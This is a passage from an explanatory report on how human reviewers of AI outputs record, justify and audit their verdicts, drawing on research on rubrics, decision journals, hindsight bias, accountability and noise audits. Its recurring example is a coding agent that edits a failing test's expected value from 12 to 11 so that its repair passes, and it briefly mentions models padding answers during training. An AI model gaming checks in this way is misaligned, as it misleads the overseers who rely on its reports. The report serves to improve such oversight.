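Most of the average gain came from the first draft, and the largest gains were on tasks with synthetic comments. For seven of the nine tasks, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so there was a clear set of criteria to recover, which real reviewers may not have. On research proposals, the task closest to difficult expert review, the score rose by only 0.42. Scores on that task varied so much between runs (the standard deviation was 0.57 without a rubric and 0.30 with the final one) that the gain could be due to chance. All the comments on that task came from a single reviewer.

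The test was easier than real reviewing in one respect, because the researchers told the model which passages the reviewer had commented on. A rubric that does well on this test might not help anyone find the right line of a transcript. The same AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote and judged the predictions, and Yoshida and colleagues say its agreement with human judges needs further testing.

The rubrics are still useful for discussion. The rubric for research proposals grew from five items to nine, including a new one about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. The reviewer could read such a rubric and strike out anything that seems wrong, which is probably easier than writing one from scratch.

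Online rubric elicitation looks similar but doesn't capture anyone's judgment. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a rubric people wrote for training a model. At each training step, an AI model compares a response from the model in training with one from an earlier or original version, and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. This is meant to catch tricks that the model picks up during training, such as padding an answer with true but irrelevant facts.

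Rezaei and colleagues also prove that, if an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the method raised the share of comparisons won from 46.4% to 55.0%. After an adjustment for answer length, the increase was only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain may reflect longer answers. The new criteria come from an AI model's judgment of what matters, so a reviewer's unstated concerns would enter the rubric only if the model happened to identify them.

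### Response time and gaze

Software can record how reviewers behave as well as what they choose. Response time is the easiest behaviour to record, and it can indicate how strong a preference is. In a common psychological model of choice, people accumulate noisy evidence until it passes a threshold for one of the options, and a stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as −1, the strength of the preference is proportional to the average choice divided by the average time. Suppose a rater always chooses A in two different comparisons, taking 10 seconds on average for the first and 40 for the second. Under the model, the first preference is four times as strong, even though the choices are identical.

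Response time indicates strength of preference best in simple choices, such as between two snacks. With long answers, reading takes up most of the time, and a rater may be quick because the choice is obvious or because they skipped some of the text. ResponseRank, which trains models on timed comparisons, therefore compares response times only within groups of similar items. An employer can also ask raters directly whether one answer is slightly or much better, as some forms already do.

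Eye-tracking shows where a reviewer looked, but people can look at something without noticing it. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for signs of cancer. Twenty did not report the gorilla, and 12 of those had looked directly at it. Records of what a reviewer looked at are better evidence that they didn't check something than that they noticed it. Ordinary software can log which files a reviewer opened, without a camera. If the log shows that the reviewer never opened the test file, the approval can't have been based on reading it.

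### Inferring nurses' worry from their charting

The best evidence that behavioural traces can be useful comes from hospitals. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to measure vital signs more often than the rules require and to add comments to the chart. The CONCERN system estimates a patient's risk from these patterns, so nurses don't have to enter a separate worry score. In a year-long trial published in 2025, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue with usual care.

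The trial covered about 60,000 hospital stays. In units with the system, patients' risk of dying at any given time was about 36% lower, and their stays were shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more frequent, perhaps because staff acted sooner on signs of trouble. The researchers assigned units at random, so these results are much stronger evidence than a correlation between worry and later illness, which can arise because worried nurses call for help.

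In the trial, acting on the inferred signal helped patients, but a doctor can't tell from the signal what the nurse noticed. The signal also depends on a habit that nurses already had for other reasons. Reviewers of AI outputs may have similar habits, such as reopening a file or searching the log again before they approve a transcript. An employer could test whether these habits predict later failures, but would need data on outcomes. Reviewers might also stop rereading if they learned that it triggers an investigation.

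*Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) proposes collecting such traces on a much larger scale. The systems would combine interaction logs, documents, experts' notes and other records over long periods to model how experts sense trouble before they can name it. Experts would confirm or reject the system's interpretations, and a new kind of manager would oversee the process. Yuan offers no data and does not claim that AI systems can do this reliably yet.

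The paper is most useful for its warnings. A hesitation may signal uncertainty, distrust or confusion about one's role, so Yuan wants systems to present their interpretations as hypotheses. Forcing such signals into fixed categories could distort the expertise they come from. Employers could use the records to monitor workers' attention and emotions, and reviewers should not have to worry that pausing over a difficult transcript will make them look slow. Yuan calls for rules on who may see the interpretations, what they may be used for and how workers can contest them.

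### Why criteria that fit may not be the reviewer's reasons

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, used the word "paramorphic" for models that reproduce a person's judgments without necessarily working the way the person does. One of Hoffman's numerical examples shows how regression weights can mislead. In a version adapted to transcripts, a reviewer's ratings correlate at 0.4 with the number of edited tests and not at all with transcript length, but longer transcripts tend to have more edited tests (a correlation of 0.71). Regression then gives edited tests a weight of 0.80 and length a weight of −0.57. The analyst might conclude that the reviewer is lenient toward long transcripts, but the weights would be the same if the reviewer did not know how long any transcript was.

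To correct for this, Hoffman multiplies each weight by the cue's own correlation with the ratings and divides by the square of the model's overall correlation. This gives 1 for edited tests and 0 for length. But no such formula helps if the analyst left out the cue that mattered. If the reviewer rejects transcripts because of edited tests and the analyst has recorded only the number of edited files, that number will get the weight, and the model will predict well only until an agent has a good reason to edit many files.

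A model can outperform a reviewer without capturing the reviewer's weights. Dawes reports in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that linear models with random weights can beat human judges, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. In the Oregon admissions data, equal weights gave an accuracy of 0.48, while weights fitted to the students' actual results gave 0.38 on new cases. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and assessing cues but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors' overall ratings of the severity of Hodgkin's disease did not predict how long 193 patients survived, but a model using the features the doctors had recorded did. An employer who wants better predictions may therefore learn more from reviewers' separate observations than from weights inferred from their verdicts.

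To find out whether a cue affects reviewers' verdicts, an employer can change that cue and nothing else. For example, it could show half of the reviewers a transcript in which the agent edited a test, and the other half the same transcript without the edit. If both groups reject it equally often, the edit made little difference, even if the regression gave it a large weight. Such experiments show what influences a verdict, but not whether the influence is a good reason. Reviewers might reject more transcripts when the agent's report contains spelling mistakes, for instance, though few of them would offer that as a justification.

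## Decision journals and justification files

Weights fitted to a hundred verdicts describe how a reviewer usually judges, but not what the reviewer was thinking about one particular transcript. To learn that, a colleague needs an account the reviewer wrote at the time. A decision journal is a dated series of such accounts, which people keep mainly to learn from. A justification file may cover the same decision, but its writer expects a manager or inspector to judge from it whether the verdict was acceptable.

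### What goes into a journal entry

Most advice on journals comes from practitioners. The template in Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping a Decision Journal* begins with the date, the decision and the variables that bear on it. An interview on the website Farnam Street recommends writing down what you expect to happen, why you expect it and, optionally, how you feel. Product on Purpose's *Decision Journal*, an online guide, adds the assumptions behind the decision and a date for checking them. With a probability and a reason for doubt included, the reviewer of the coding transcript might write:

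| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 4 May 2026, 17:40 |
| Options | Accept, reject, or ask for a second reviewer |
| Verdict | Reject |
| Expected result | 80% that the repair fails on at least one valid input when an engineer tests it |
| Reasons | A test failed, and the agent then changed its expected result from 12 to 11 |
| Best reason I may be wrong | The old test may have counted the last day twice |
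| What would change my mind | A specification that gives 11 |
| How I feel | Uneasy before I found the edit; last transcript of the day |
| Check on | 4 November 2026 |

Nobody will install a rejected repair, so its flaws may never show up in use. The entry therefore names a test that an engineer can run. The line about feelings lets the reviewer record a hunch without inventing a reason for it, and after a year of entries the reviewer could check whether late-afternoon hunches are worse than morning ones. Plain wording also matters, because Farnam Street lists jargon, along with hindsight, as a common way for people to avoid responsibility for their own decisions. The phrase "changed its expected result from 12 to 11" is much harder to reinterpret later than "concerns about test integrity".

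In a justification file, the same reviewer might write, "Rejected because tests must stay as strict as before. The agent altered an expected value in the test file. I read the full log and followed the review guidelines." All of this may be true, and an inspector can check it quickly. But it leaves out the 20% chance that the repair is sound, the possible mistake in the old test, and the fact that the reviewer felt uneasy before finding the edit.

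### How people misremember their own predictions

Journals are meant to counter hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once you know that it happened. In an early study of this bias, *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to either China or the Soviet Union, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to eight months later, they asked the students, without warning, to reproduce their estimates. Students who couldn't remember an estimate had to give the one they would have given before the trip. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

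Among the students whose errors leaned in one direction or the other, about three quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. For events they thought had not happened, the expected error was to remember giving lower probabilities, but only 57% erred that way, which could easily be chance.

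The errors could be large. The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the students' answers suggest that a student who had given an event a 20% chance would later remember giving it about 61% if they believed it had happened, and about 20% if not. The 61% is a rough estimate because few unlikely events happened. Still, a reviewer who accepts a repair they think has a 20% chance of failing may, after it fails, sincerely remember having expected it to fail.

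Making a prediction did little to help the students remember it accurately. The researchers also asked students who had made no predictions what they would have said before the trip, and their answers showed much the same bias. So reviewers have to store their probabilities, not just think of them or say them aloud.

Hindsight bias also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Students reported that 16% of the events they had originally given a 5% chance had happened. Of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, hardly any had happened. Someone relying on memory would conclude that events had rarely surprised them and would see little reason to predict differently next time.

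Learning an outcome can be a good reason to change one's view of how likely it was. If someone draws a blue ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of colours, the urn probably holds more blue balls than one would otherwise have guessed. But it is a mistake to believe that one held the new view all along.

Later research confirmed the bias but suggests it is usually modest. In a 1991 meta-analysis of 122 studies, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the size of the estimate. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues put the average effect across 95 studies at 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size on a different scale. With an effect that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't.

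The colleague who audits the decision has the same problem. In an earlier experiment that Fischhoff and Beyth describe, people who knew how events had turned out tried to answer as if they didn't, but their answers were still closer to those of people who knew than to those of people who didn't. A colleague who has heard that the repair failed will probably find the clues in the log more obvious than they were in May. The journal corrects the reviewer's memory but can't remove the colleague's knowledge of the outcome. An employer could reduce the problem by having the colleague assess the reviewer's reasoning before learning the outcome.

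### Whether keeping a journal improves decisions

We know of no controlled trial of decision journals, either with reviewers of AI outputs or with anyone else. Even Product on Purpose, which offers a journal template, acknowledges that controlled evidence that journaling improves outcomes is limited. It recommends journals because they make a later review more honest, a smaller claim that is easier to defend.

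*Decision Advisor* (Sadurska, Greenberg and Castle, 2024) describes the closest trial to a test of decision journals. It was a randomised trial of a digital program that helps people organise their thoughts about a hard choice and compare the options. Travis M. and Greenberg later relaunched the program without the parts that the trial had led the team to consider unhelpful. Because the program helps people choose rather than preserving what they thought, the trial can't show whether journals work. But it suggests that sensible-looking questions may be a waste of time, so an employer should test each field of a journal form before making it compulsory.

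Some of those fields have been the subject of experiments on their own, and the reason against one's own verdict has the clearest support.

### Writing down a reason to doubt the verdict

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. They first did this without giving reasons. In the first experiment, 68 people then answered ten more questions, this time listing every reason they could think of for and against each answer before choosing.

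In the second experiment, people chose an answer first, then wrote only one or two reasons before stating their confidence. One group gave the best reason for their answer, another gave the best reason against it, and a third gave both. The results below come from Koriat and colleagues' tables. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the percentage of correct answers. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and how often people were right, so zero is perfect.

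| Reasons written | Overconfidence, without → with reasons | Calibration error, without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All, for and against both answers | 9.1 → 2.8 points | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against the chosen answer | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One for and one against | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Giving a reason in favour of the answer had almost no effect, probably because people think of such reasons anyway. This suggests that forms that ask only why the reviewer reached a verdict would also have little effect. Giving a reason against the answer improved calibration significantly, and so did writing the full list, which took about three minutes per question.

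The group that wrote one supporting and one contrary reason did not improve significantly. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the supporting reason influenced the contrary one, which in many cases merely qualified it. But this group's calibration error fell by 0.006, the same as in the group that wrote only a contrary reason, so the apparent difference between the two groups may be noise. A further 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and they did not improve either. This doesn't support asking for reasons first, though some of them may have silently chosen before they wrote.

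Contrary reasons are also hard to produce. Eleven of the 66 people who had to write them gave mostly supporting reasons instead. The researchers left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration remained significant with them included.

The volunteers answered from memory, while a reviewer who writes "the old test may have counted the last day twice" can check the specification. That should make the exercise more useful in transcript review. But the exercise worked partly by lowering confidence, so it could worsen the calibration of a reviewer who is already too cautious.

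### What accurate forecasters write

A colleague may be able to learn something from reviewers' written reasons before the outcome is known. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse the reasons people gave in forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's wish for attention, and another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. The second forecaster was using a comparison class, a set of similar cases that shows how often something happens.

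The software also measured how much writers weighed competing views (more "however") or added points on one side (more "moreover"). In a group of 485 forecasters, accuracy correlated at 0.18 with using comparison classes, 0.20 with weighing competing views, 0.11 with adding points on one side and 0.12 with length. In a second, larger set of tournament data, the correlations were 0.32 for using comparison classes and 0.28 for weighing competing views.

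A reviewer could use a comparison class by writing "this agent has edited a failing test in 20 earlier transcripts, and 15 of those repairs were flawed". But even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, so an employer shouldn't use features like this to decide whether one verdict is right, or even to rank a small team.

In the fourth year of the larger tournament, forecasters also ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. How often they ticked it correlated at only 0.15 with their accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the measure that software derived from their text. The two measures correlated only weakly with each other (0.29). Similarly, a ticked box labelled "I checked the tests" may be much weaker evidence than a sentence about what the reviewer found in them.

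These are correlations, so they don't show that writing "however" makes anyone more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues' results suggest it may not. Knowing that the organisers would judge the quality of their reasoning added about 21 words to forecasters' typical rationales, which were otherwise about 32 words long, but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations. Working in a team added 9 words and improved accuracy by 0.18.

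### Judging reviewers on their reasoning or their results

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people must answer for how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, in which they must answer only for whether it was right. A justification file supports process accountability, and a file of scored probabilities supports outcome accountability.

Early laboratory work mostly favoured process accountability. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared it with outcome accountability in 1996. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that people who had to justify their judgments in that research were better calibrated but also used irrelevant information more often. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) had found similar mixed effects in *Accountability*. People who expected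 to justify their predictions made better use of extra relevant facts, but irrelevant facts also made their predictions less decisive. A reviewer who has to defend a verdict might soften a well-founded suspicion about an edited test because the agent's code is tidy and its report is polite.

The benefits also depend on the task. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability worked better than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each cue contributes independently, but not on tasks where the cues have to be interpreted together. Much transcript review is of the second kind, since the meaning of an edited test, for example, depends on whether the agent's report mentions it.

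Hoffmann and colleagues found that explaining judgments did not improve accuracy on either kind of task. Their participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as leg length. Some had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. When judging new bugs required combining cues, the typical error was 6.2 for people who had explained judgments and 5.5 for those who had not. On the simpler task, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. The statistical analysis favoured no difference between the groups. The only effect of having to explain a judgment was to make people less confident in it. These results suggest that occasional explanations have little effect on accuracy, at least when people also learn the right answer after every practice case.

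Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran the largest experiment, a ten-month study reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both with equal weight. Half of the process score came from behaviour, such as how often people updated their forecasts. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well those reasons applied the training guidelines.

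The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored them on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. For individual forecasters, the gap between the accuracy and process groups was only 0.018 and barely significant, but it was larger on questions that came later in the year. A separate group that was not accountable to anyone scored much worse, at 0.411, but its members were not randomly assigned.

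The accuracy group also received better feedback. Its members got a score whenever a question closed, while members of the process group learned what had happened but got no accuracy score until the season was over. The accuracy group's advantage may therefore come from the scores rather than from not having to justify themselves. Either explanation supports employers sending reviewers their accuracy scores and not replacing those scores with grades for good reasoning.

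Process accountability made the written reasons more persuasive. Other forecasters changed their predictions after reading 10.6% of the process group's comments and 8.2% of the accuracy group's. These changes improved the reader's forecast 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups' comments. A reviewer who writes for an audience can therefore help colleagues, but writing a more convincing file doesn't show that the reviewer is more accurate.

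For work such as research proposals, whose outcomes may not be known for years, an employer has to rely on the reasoning. The tournament can't show how well that works, because all of its questions had clear answers within the year.

### Files written for an inspector

Auditors routinely write memos to justify their judgments to the senior colleagues who review their work. In 2003, Christopher Agoglia, Thomas Kida and Dennis Hanno compared several memo formats and found that the format affected the judgments of both the writers and their reviewers. The design of a form can therefore affect the verdict recorded on it. David Piercey's 2011 research found that having to document a risk affected auditors differently depending on whether they stated it in words or as a number. This is another reason to ask for a probability, since a word like "moderate" lets the writer adjust the risk to fit the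 justification.

Writers also adapt to the people who will read the file. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, notes that in an advertising agency the research staff favour numbers and analysis, while the creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. Requiring managers to justify themselves can push them toward the style their own side prefers, which makes it harder for the two sides to agree. A security specialist and a writing expert who review the same agent might also find it harder to agree if each writes for their own department.

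The experiments with Chinese judges suggested that preparing a justification gives the writer time to think, but that the finished text can still leave out what mattered. A justification can also be untrue. The most direct test of this comes from hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and requires them to give a reason if they override a warning. In 2013, Sarah Slight and colleagues compared the reasons for a sample of overrides with the patients' charts, in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. In 121 cases, the reviewers considered the override appropriate and the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended. The charts showed this monitoring in only 43 of them (36%). Doctors also sometimes wrote that a patient had already taken the two drugs together when nothing in the chart confirmed it.

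The sample came from the doctors who overrode warnings most often. Some may have monitored patients without noting it, and others may have meant to but forgotten. Either way, their entry dismissed the warning. Similarly, a programmer who has to give a reason before letting a coding assistant run a risky command may type "will check the output" and never look. An employer can test such promises only if it also keeps evidence of what people did next.

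### When a file records thinking and when it builds a defence

Timing is one of the main differences between decision journals and justification files. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, had people read a stranger's answers to part of a personality test and predict the stranger's other behaviour. People who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and stated more appropriate confidence. Those who learned this only after reading the answers did no better on these measures than people who never had to justify theirs, presumably because they had already formed an impression and were only defending it.

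In a 1999 review of the field, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under certain conditions. People need to know that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they should not know what the audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask about their reasoning. People who know which answer the audience wants tend to give it, and those who have already committed themselves look for arguments to support their position.

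Many justification files meet none of these conditions. A reviewer who is asked for a reason only after a customer complains will write a defence, as will one whose managers plainly want a model approved before its launch date. Detailed guidelines can make this worse because, as Chang and colleagues note, someone who has followed best practice can claim to have done everything possible even when the result is bad. Reviewers can then use the file to protect themselves whether or not the verdict was sound.

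This conflicts with the demand for early, spontaneous verdicts. Telling reviewers in advance that they must justify themselves should make them think harder, but their first verdict will no longer be a pure hunch. An employer who wants to study hunches can collect them on some outputs without asking for reasons. For high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model, careful thought probably matters more than a first impression.

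How the employer uses the entries matters as much as the questions on the form. If a manager can quote "the old test may have counted the last day twice" in a disciplinary meeting, reviewers will stop admitting such doubts, and the journal will turn into a justification file. If a reviewer rejects several repairs at 80% confidence and one turns out to be sound, that doesn't prove bad judgment. Employers can reduce the pressure to hide doubts by scoring probabilities over many cases and by agreeing not to punish people for doubts they wrote down.

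A colleague can also check a reviewer's files for signs of defensive writing, such as probabilities that are always 95% or higher, a line for contrary reasons that always reads "none", and the same sentence about following the guidelines under every verdict. Easy cases could produce the same pattern. But if a quarter of those verdicts prove wrong, the reviewer was either badly overconfident or writing to satisfy an inspector, and the files do little to explain why the verdicts were wrong.

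## Checking the records later

A colleague can spot defensive writing by reading a reviewer's files. Checking whether the verdicts were sound takes more work, and the possible checks depend on what the employer stored at the time.

### Five checks and the records they need

The most direct check is to score reviewers' verdicts against outcomes. For this, the record needs a probability, a definition of the event and a date by which someone will check whether it happened, but not the reviewer's reasons. If the record contains only verdicts, an employer can still count how many of the rejected outputs were really flawed. This cruder check gives a reviewer who was 55% sure the same credit or blame as one who was certain.

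In a blind repeat review, the employer puts an old transcript back in the queue without telling the reviewer and compares the two verdicts. The reviewer must see exactly what they saw the first time, including any AI summary, and use the same version of the criteria. Otherwise the verdicts may differ only because the material or criteria changed. Reviewers may also recognise a long transcript and repeat their old verdict from memory. Waiting a few months and changing the names of files and variables makes this less likely. If the reviewer wrote reasons, the employer can also ask whether the reviewer still finds them convincing, as VariErr did in its second round.

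In an independent review, a second person gets the same material and guidelines as the first reviewer but doesn't see the first verdict or the reason for it. Asking a senior colleague to "confirm" a rejection is a weaker check, because the colleague starts from a conclusion and may find evidence to fit it.

The employer can also remove the verdict, and any words that give it away, from a record and ask someone who has never seen the transcript what the reviewer decided. The record must include a written reason, or criterion scores with their weights. "Expected value changed from 12 to 11 to hide a wrong result" should pass this test, unlike "looked at code quality". If reviewers accept 82 of every 100 transcripts, a reader who always guesses "accept" will be right 82% of the time, so the employer should test equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Most of the PRIMEAPE rationales for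 wrong verdicts would also pass, so the reader should then open the log and check the facts.

An employer can compare the reasons a reviewer gave in similar cases. Suppose software finds 30 transcripts in which an agent changed a test's expected result, and the reviewer rejected 18 and accepted 12. The reasons may explain the difference, for example if the agent corrected a real mistake in the test in all 12 accepted cases. But if the reviewer wrote "tests must stay as strict as before" under the rejections and nothing about tests under the acceptances, they may have applied the rule only to work they already disliked. The employer should find similar cases by searching the transcripts, because searching the reasons for the word "test" would miss every case in which the reviewer ignored the edit.

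### The noise audit

An employer can combine repeat and independent reviews in a noise audit, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe in their 2021 book *Noise*. Several people judge the same realistic cases without consulting each other, and the organisers measure how much their answers differ. In an audit at an insurance company, the premiums that two underwriters set for the same customer typically differed by 55% of their average, whereas executives had expected about 10%.

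Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the judgments around their average. Together they make up the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise has three parts, whose squares also add up:

- Level noise arises because some reviewers are harsher than others on average.
- Pattern noise arises because reviewers react differently to particular cases. One may be hard on edited tests and lenient about vague reports, while another is the opposite.
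- Occasion noise arises because the same person judges the same case differently at different times. (The book counts it as part of pattern noise, which doesn't affect the arithmetic.)

Suppose reviewers A and B estimate how many of 100 hidden tests each of two repairs will fail. A month later they estimate again, without recognising the transcripts:

| | Tests failed | A, first | A, second | B, first | B, second |
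|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair 1 | 20 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 16 |
| Repair 2 | 40 | 48 | 44 | 42 | 46 |

The eight errors average 5, so bias² is 25. Their squares average 54, which leaves 29 for noise²:

- Level noise: A's estimates average 39 and B's average 31. Each is 4 away from the joint average of 35, and 4² = 16.
- Pattern noise: A is 8 points higher than B overall, but 14 points higher on repair 1 and only 2 points higher on repair 2. Each reviewer's average for each repair is therefore 3 away from what their general harshness would predict, and 3² = 9.
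- Occasion noise: every estimate is 2 away from that reviewer's own average for that repair, and 2² = 4.

Subtracting 5 from every estimate would remove the bias and cut the mean squared error from 54 to 29. Getting A and B to use the same scale would cut it by another 16. Pattern noise is harder to remove because A and B disagree about what matters, but their written reasons may show why they disagree. Averaging several people's judgments reduces all three kinds of noise but not the bias.

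The employer can calculate the noise without knowing how many tests the repairs failed, so the audit is useful for work such as research proposals, whose quality may stay unknown for years. But it can't detect a misconception that all the reviewers share, because that causes bias rather than noise.

A real audit needs many more people and cases. It also needs a statistical correction, because an average of two judgments still contains some occasion noise, which would otherwise count as pattern noise. An ordinary queue can't supply the data if only one person judges each transcript, since reviewer A may look harsher than reviewer B only because A received worse transcripts. The equation treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, so an employer who worries more about missed flaws than false alarms should count the two separately.

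### Outcomes that nobody sees

Most employers learn how an output turned out only if they release it. Suppose a reviewer accepts 800 of 1,000 repairs and rejects 200, and 40 of the accepted repairs fail in use. If all the rejected repairs were sound, the reviewer caught none of the 40 flawed ones. If all 200 were flawed, the reviewer caught 200 of 240, or 83%. The recorded outcomes fit both cases. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

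The employer can check a reviewer's calibration only on the repairs that were accepted, which are those the reviewer gave a low enough probability of being faulty. It never learns whether the repairs the reviewer thought 80% likely to be faulty are faulty 80% of the time. Even in accepted repairs, some faults are less likely to be found than others, because people soon notice a fault in software they use every day but may never notice one in software they rarely open.

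Fully investigating a random sample of repairs reduces the problem. After the reviewer has entered all the verdicts, software draws the sample from both the accepted and the rejected repairs. Specialists who don't know the verdicts then examine each one as thoroughly as they would a serious failure. Suppose they investigate a tenth of each group and find flaws in 14 of 20 rejected repairs and 6 of 80 accepted ones. Each investigated repair represents ten, so the reviewer caught about 140 flawed repairs and missed about 60, a detection rate of 70%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only six flawed repairs found among the accepted ones, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 120.

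The employer may prefer to investigate half the rejections and a tenth of the acceptances. Each investigated rejection then represents two rejected repairs, and each investigated acceptance represents ten accepted ones, so the file has to record every case's chance of selection. If a manager adds suspicious cases by hand, the employer should leave them out of the calculation.

Engineers can still test a repair after a reviewer rejects it, but no investigation can show whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. To learn how often such applicants repay, the lender would have to approve a random few of them and accept the losses. An employer shouldn't run that kind of experiment with outputs that could seriously hurt someone.

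### How many planted cases a reviewer needs

If few outputs are flawed, random investigation turns up too few flaws to measure one reviewer's detection rate. Planted errors supply as many as the employer wants. The number required follows from the standard formula for estimating a proportion:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the detection rate the employer expects, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 61.5, so the employer needs about 62 planted cases per reviewer. Other targets require very different numbers:

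| Expected detection rate | Margin of error | Planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 points | 16 |
| 80% | 10 points | 62 |
| 80% | 5 points | 246 |
| 50% | 10 points | 97 |

A reviewer who catches 50 of 62 planted errors isn't clearly better than one who catches 44. If two reviewers' detection rates are near 80% and 70%, each would need to review about 143 cases to measure the gap to within 10 points. When ten reviewers divide 62 cases, the results give a rough detection rate for the team, but each person reviews only about six cases, too few for a useful individual estimate.

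If one transcript in 20 contains a planted error, a reviewer has to read 1,240 transcripts to encounter 62 planted errors. At ten minutes per transcript, that takes about 207 hours, only about ten of them spent on transcripts with planted errors. Planting errors more densely would be faster but could make the results misleading. In visual search experiments published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewers who meet a flaw in every second transcript may therefore seem more alert than they are in ordinary work.

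The formula also assumes that the planted errors are independent, and it covers only missed flaws. To measure false alarms, the employer needs a separate set of transcripts that specialists have confirmed to be sound.

### Timestamps and hashes

These checks are unreliable if someone has rewritten the records after learning the outcome. An employer can guard against this with hashes and timestamps. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. Changing "80%" to "60%" in a journal entry produces a completely different code. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly create a different file with the same hash.

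When a reviewer saves an entry, the software calculates the entry's hash and sends only the hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. Years later, an auditor can recalculate the hash from the stored entry. If it matches the signed one, the entry existed in exactly this form by that time. A timestamp from the employer's own server is weaker evidence, because an administrator can change the clock.

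The software should add a long random string to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who had the hash of a short entry such as "reject, 80%" could work out the entry by hashing every likely verdict and probability until one matched.

A reviewer could also store one entry that predicts failure and another that predicts success, then show only the one that came true. To prevent this, the employer can keep all entries in a single chain, where each entry includes the hash of the previous one. Removing an entry then breaks the chain. The outside service should also hold the latest hash, or someone could delete entries from the end without being detected.

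These checks prove when a record existed, but not that it reflects what the reviewer believed. A reviewer can write "80%" while believing 50%, or paste in a justification that an AI model wrote. Logged reading times can reveal that a reviewer gave a verdict after 15 seconds, but they can't show whether a reviewer who took 40 minutes was reading carefully or was away from the desk.

### What law and official guidance require

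Laws on human review mostly concern decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, so they rarely apply to someone who reviews coding transcripts or rates chatbot answers for training.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, credit and education. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that deploy the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs mainly describe what the system did. Article 12 doesn't require them to identify the people who verified the results unless the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

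Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires these people to write down why they accepted or overrode an output.

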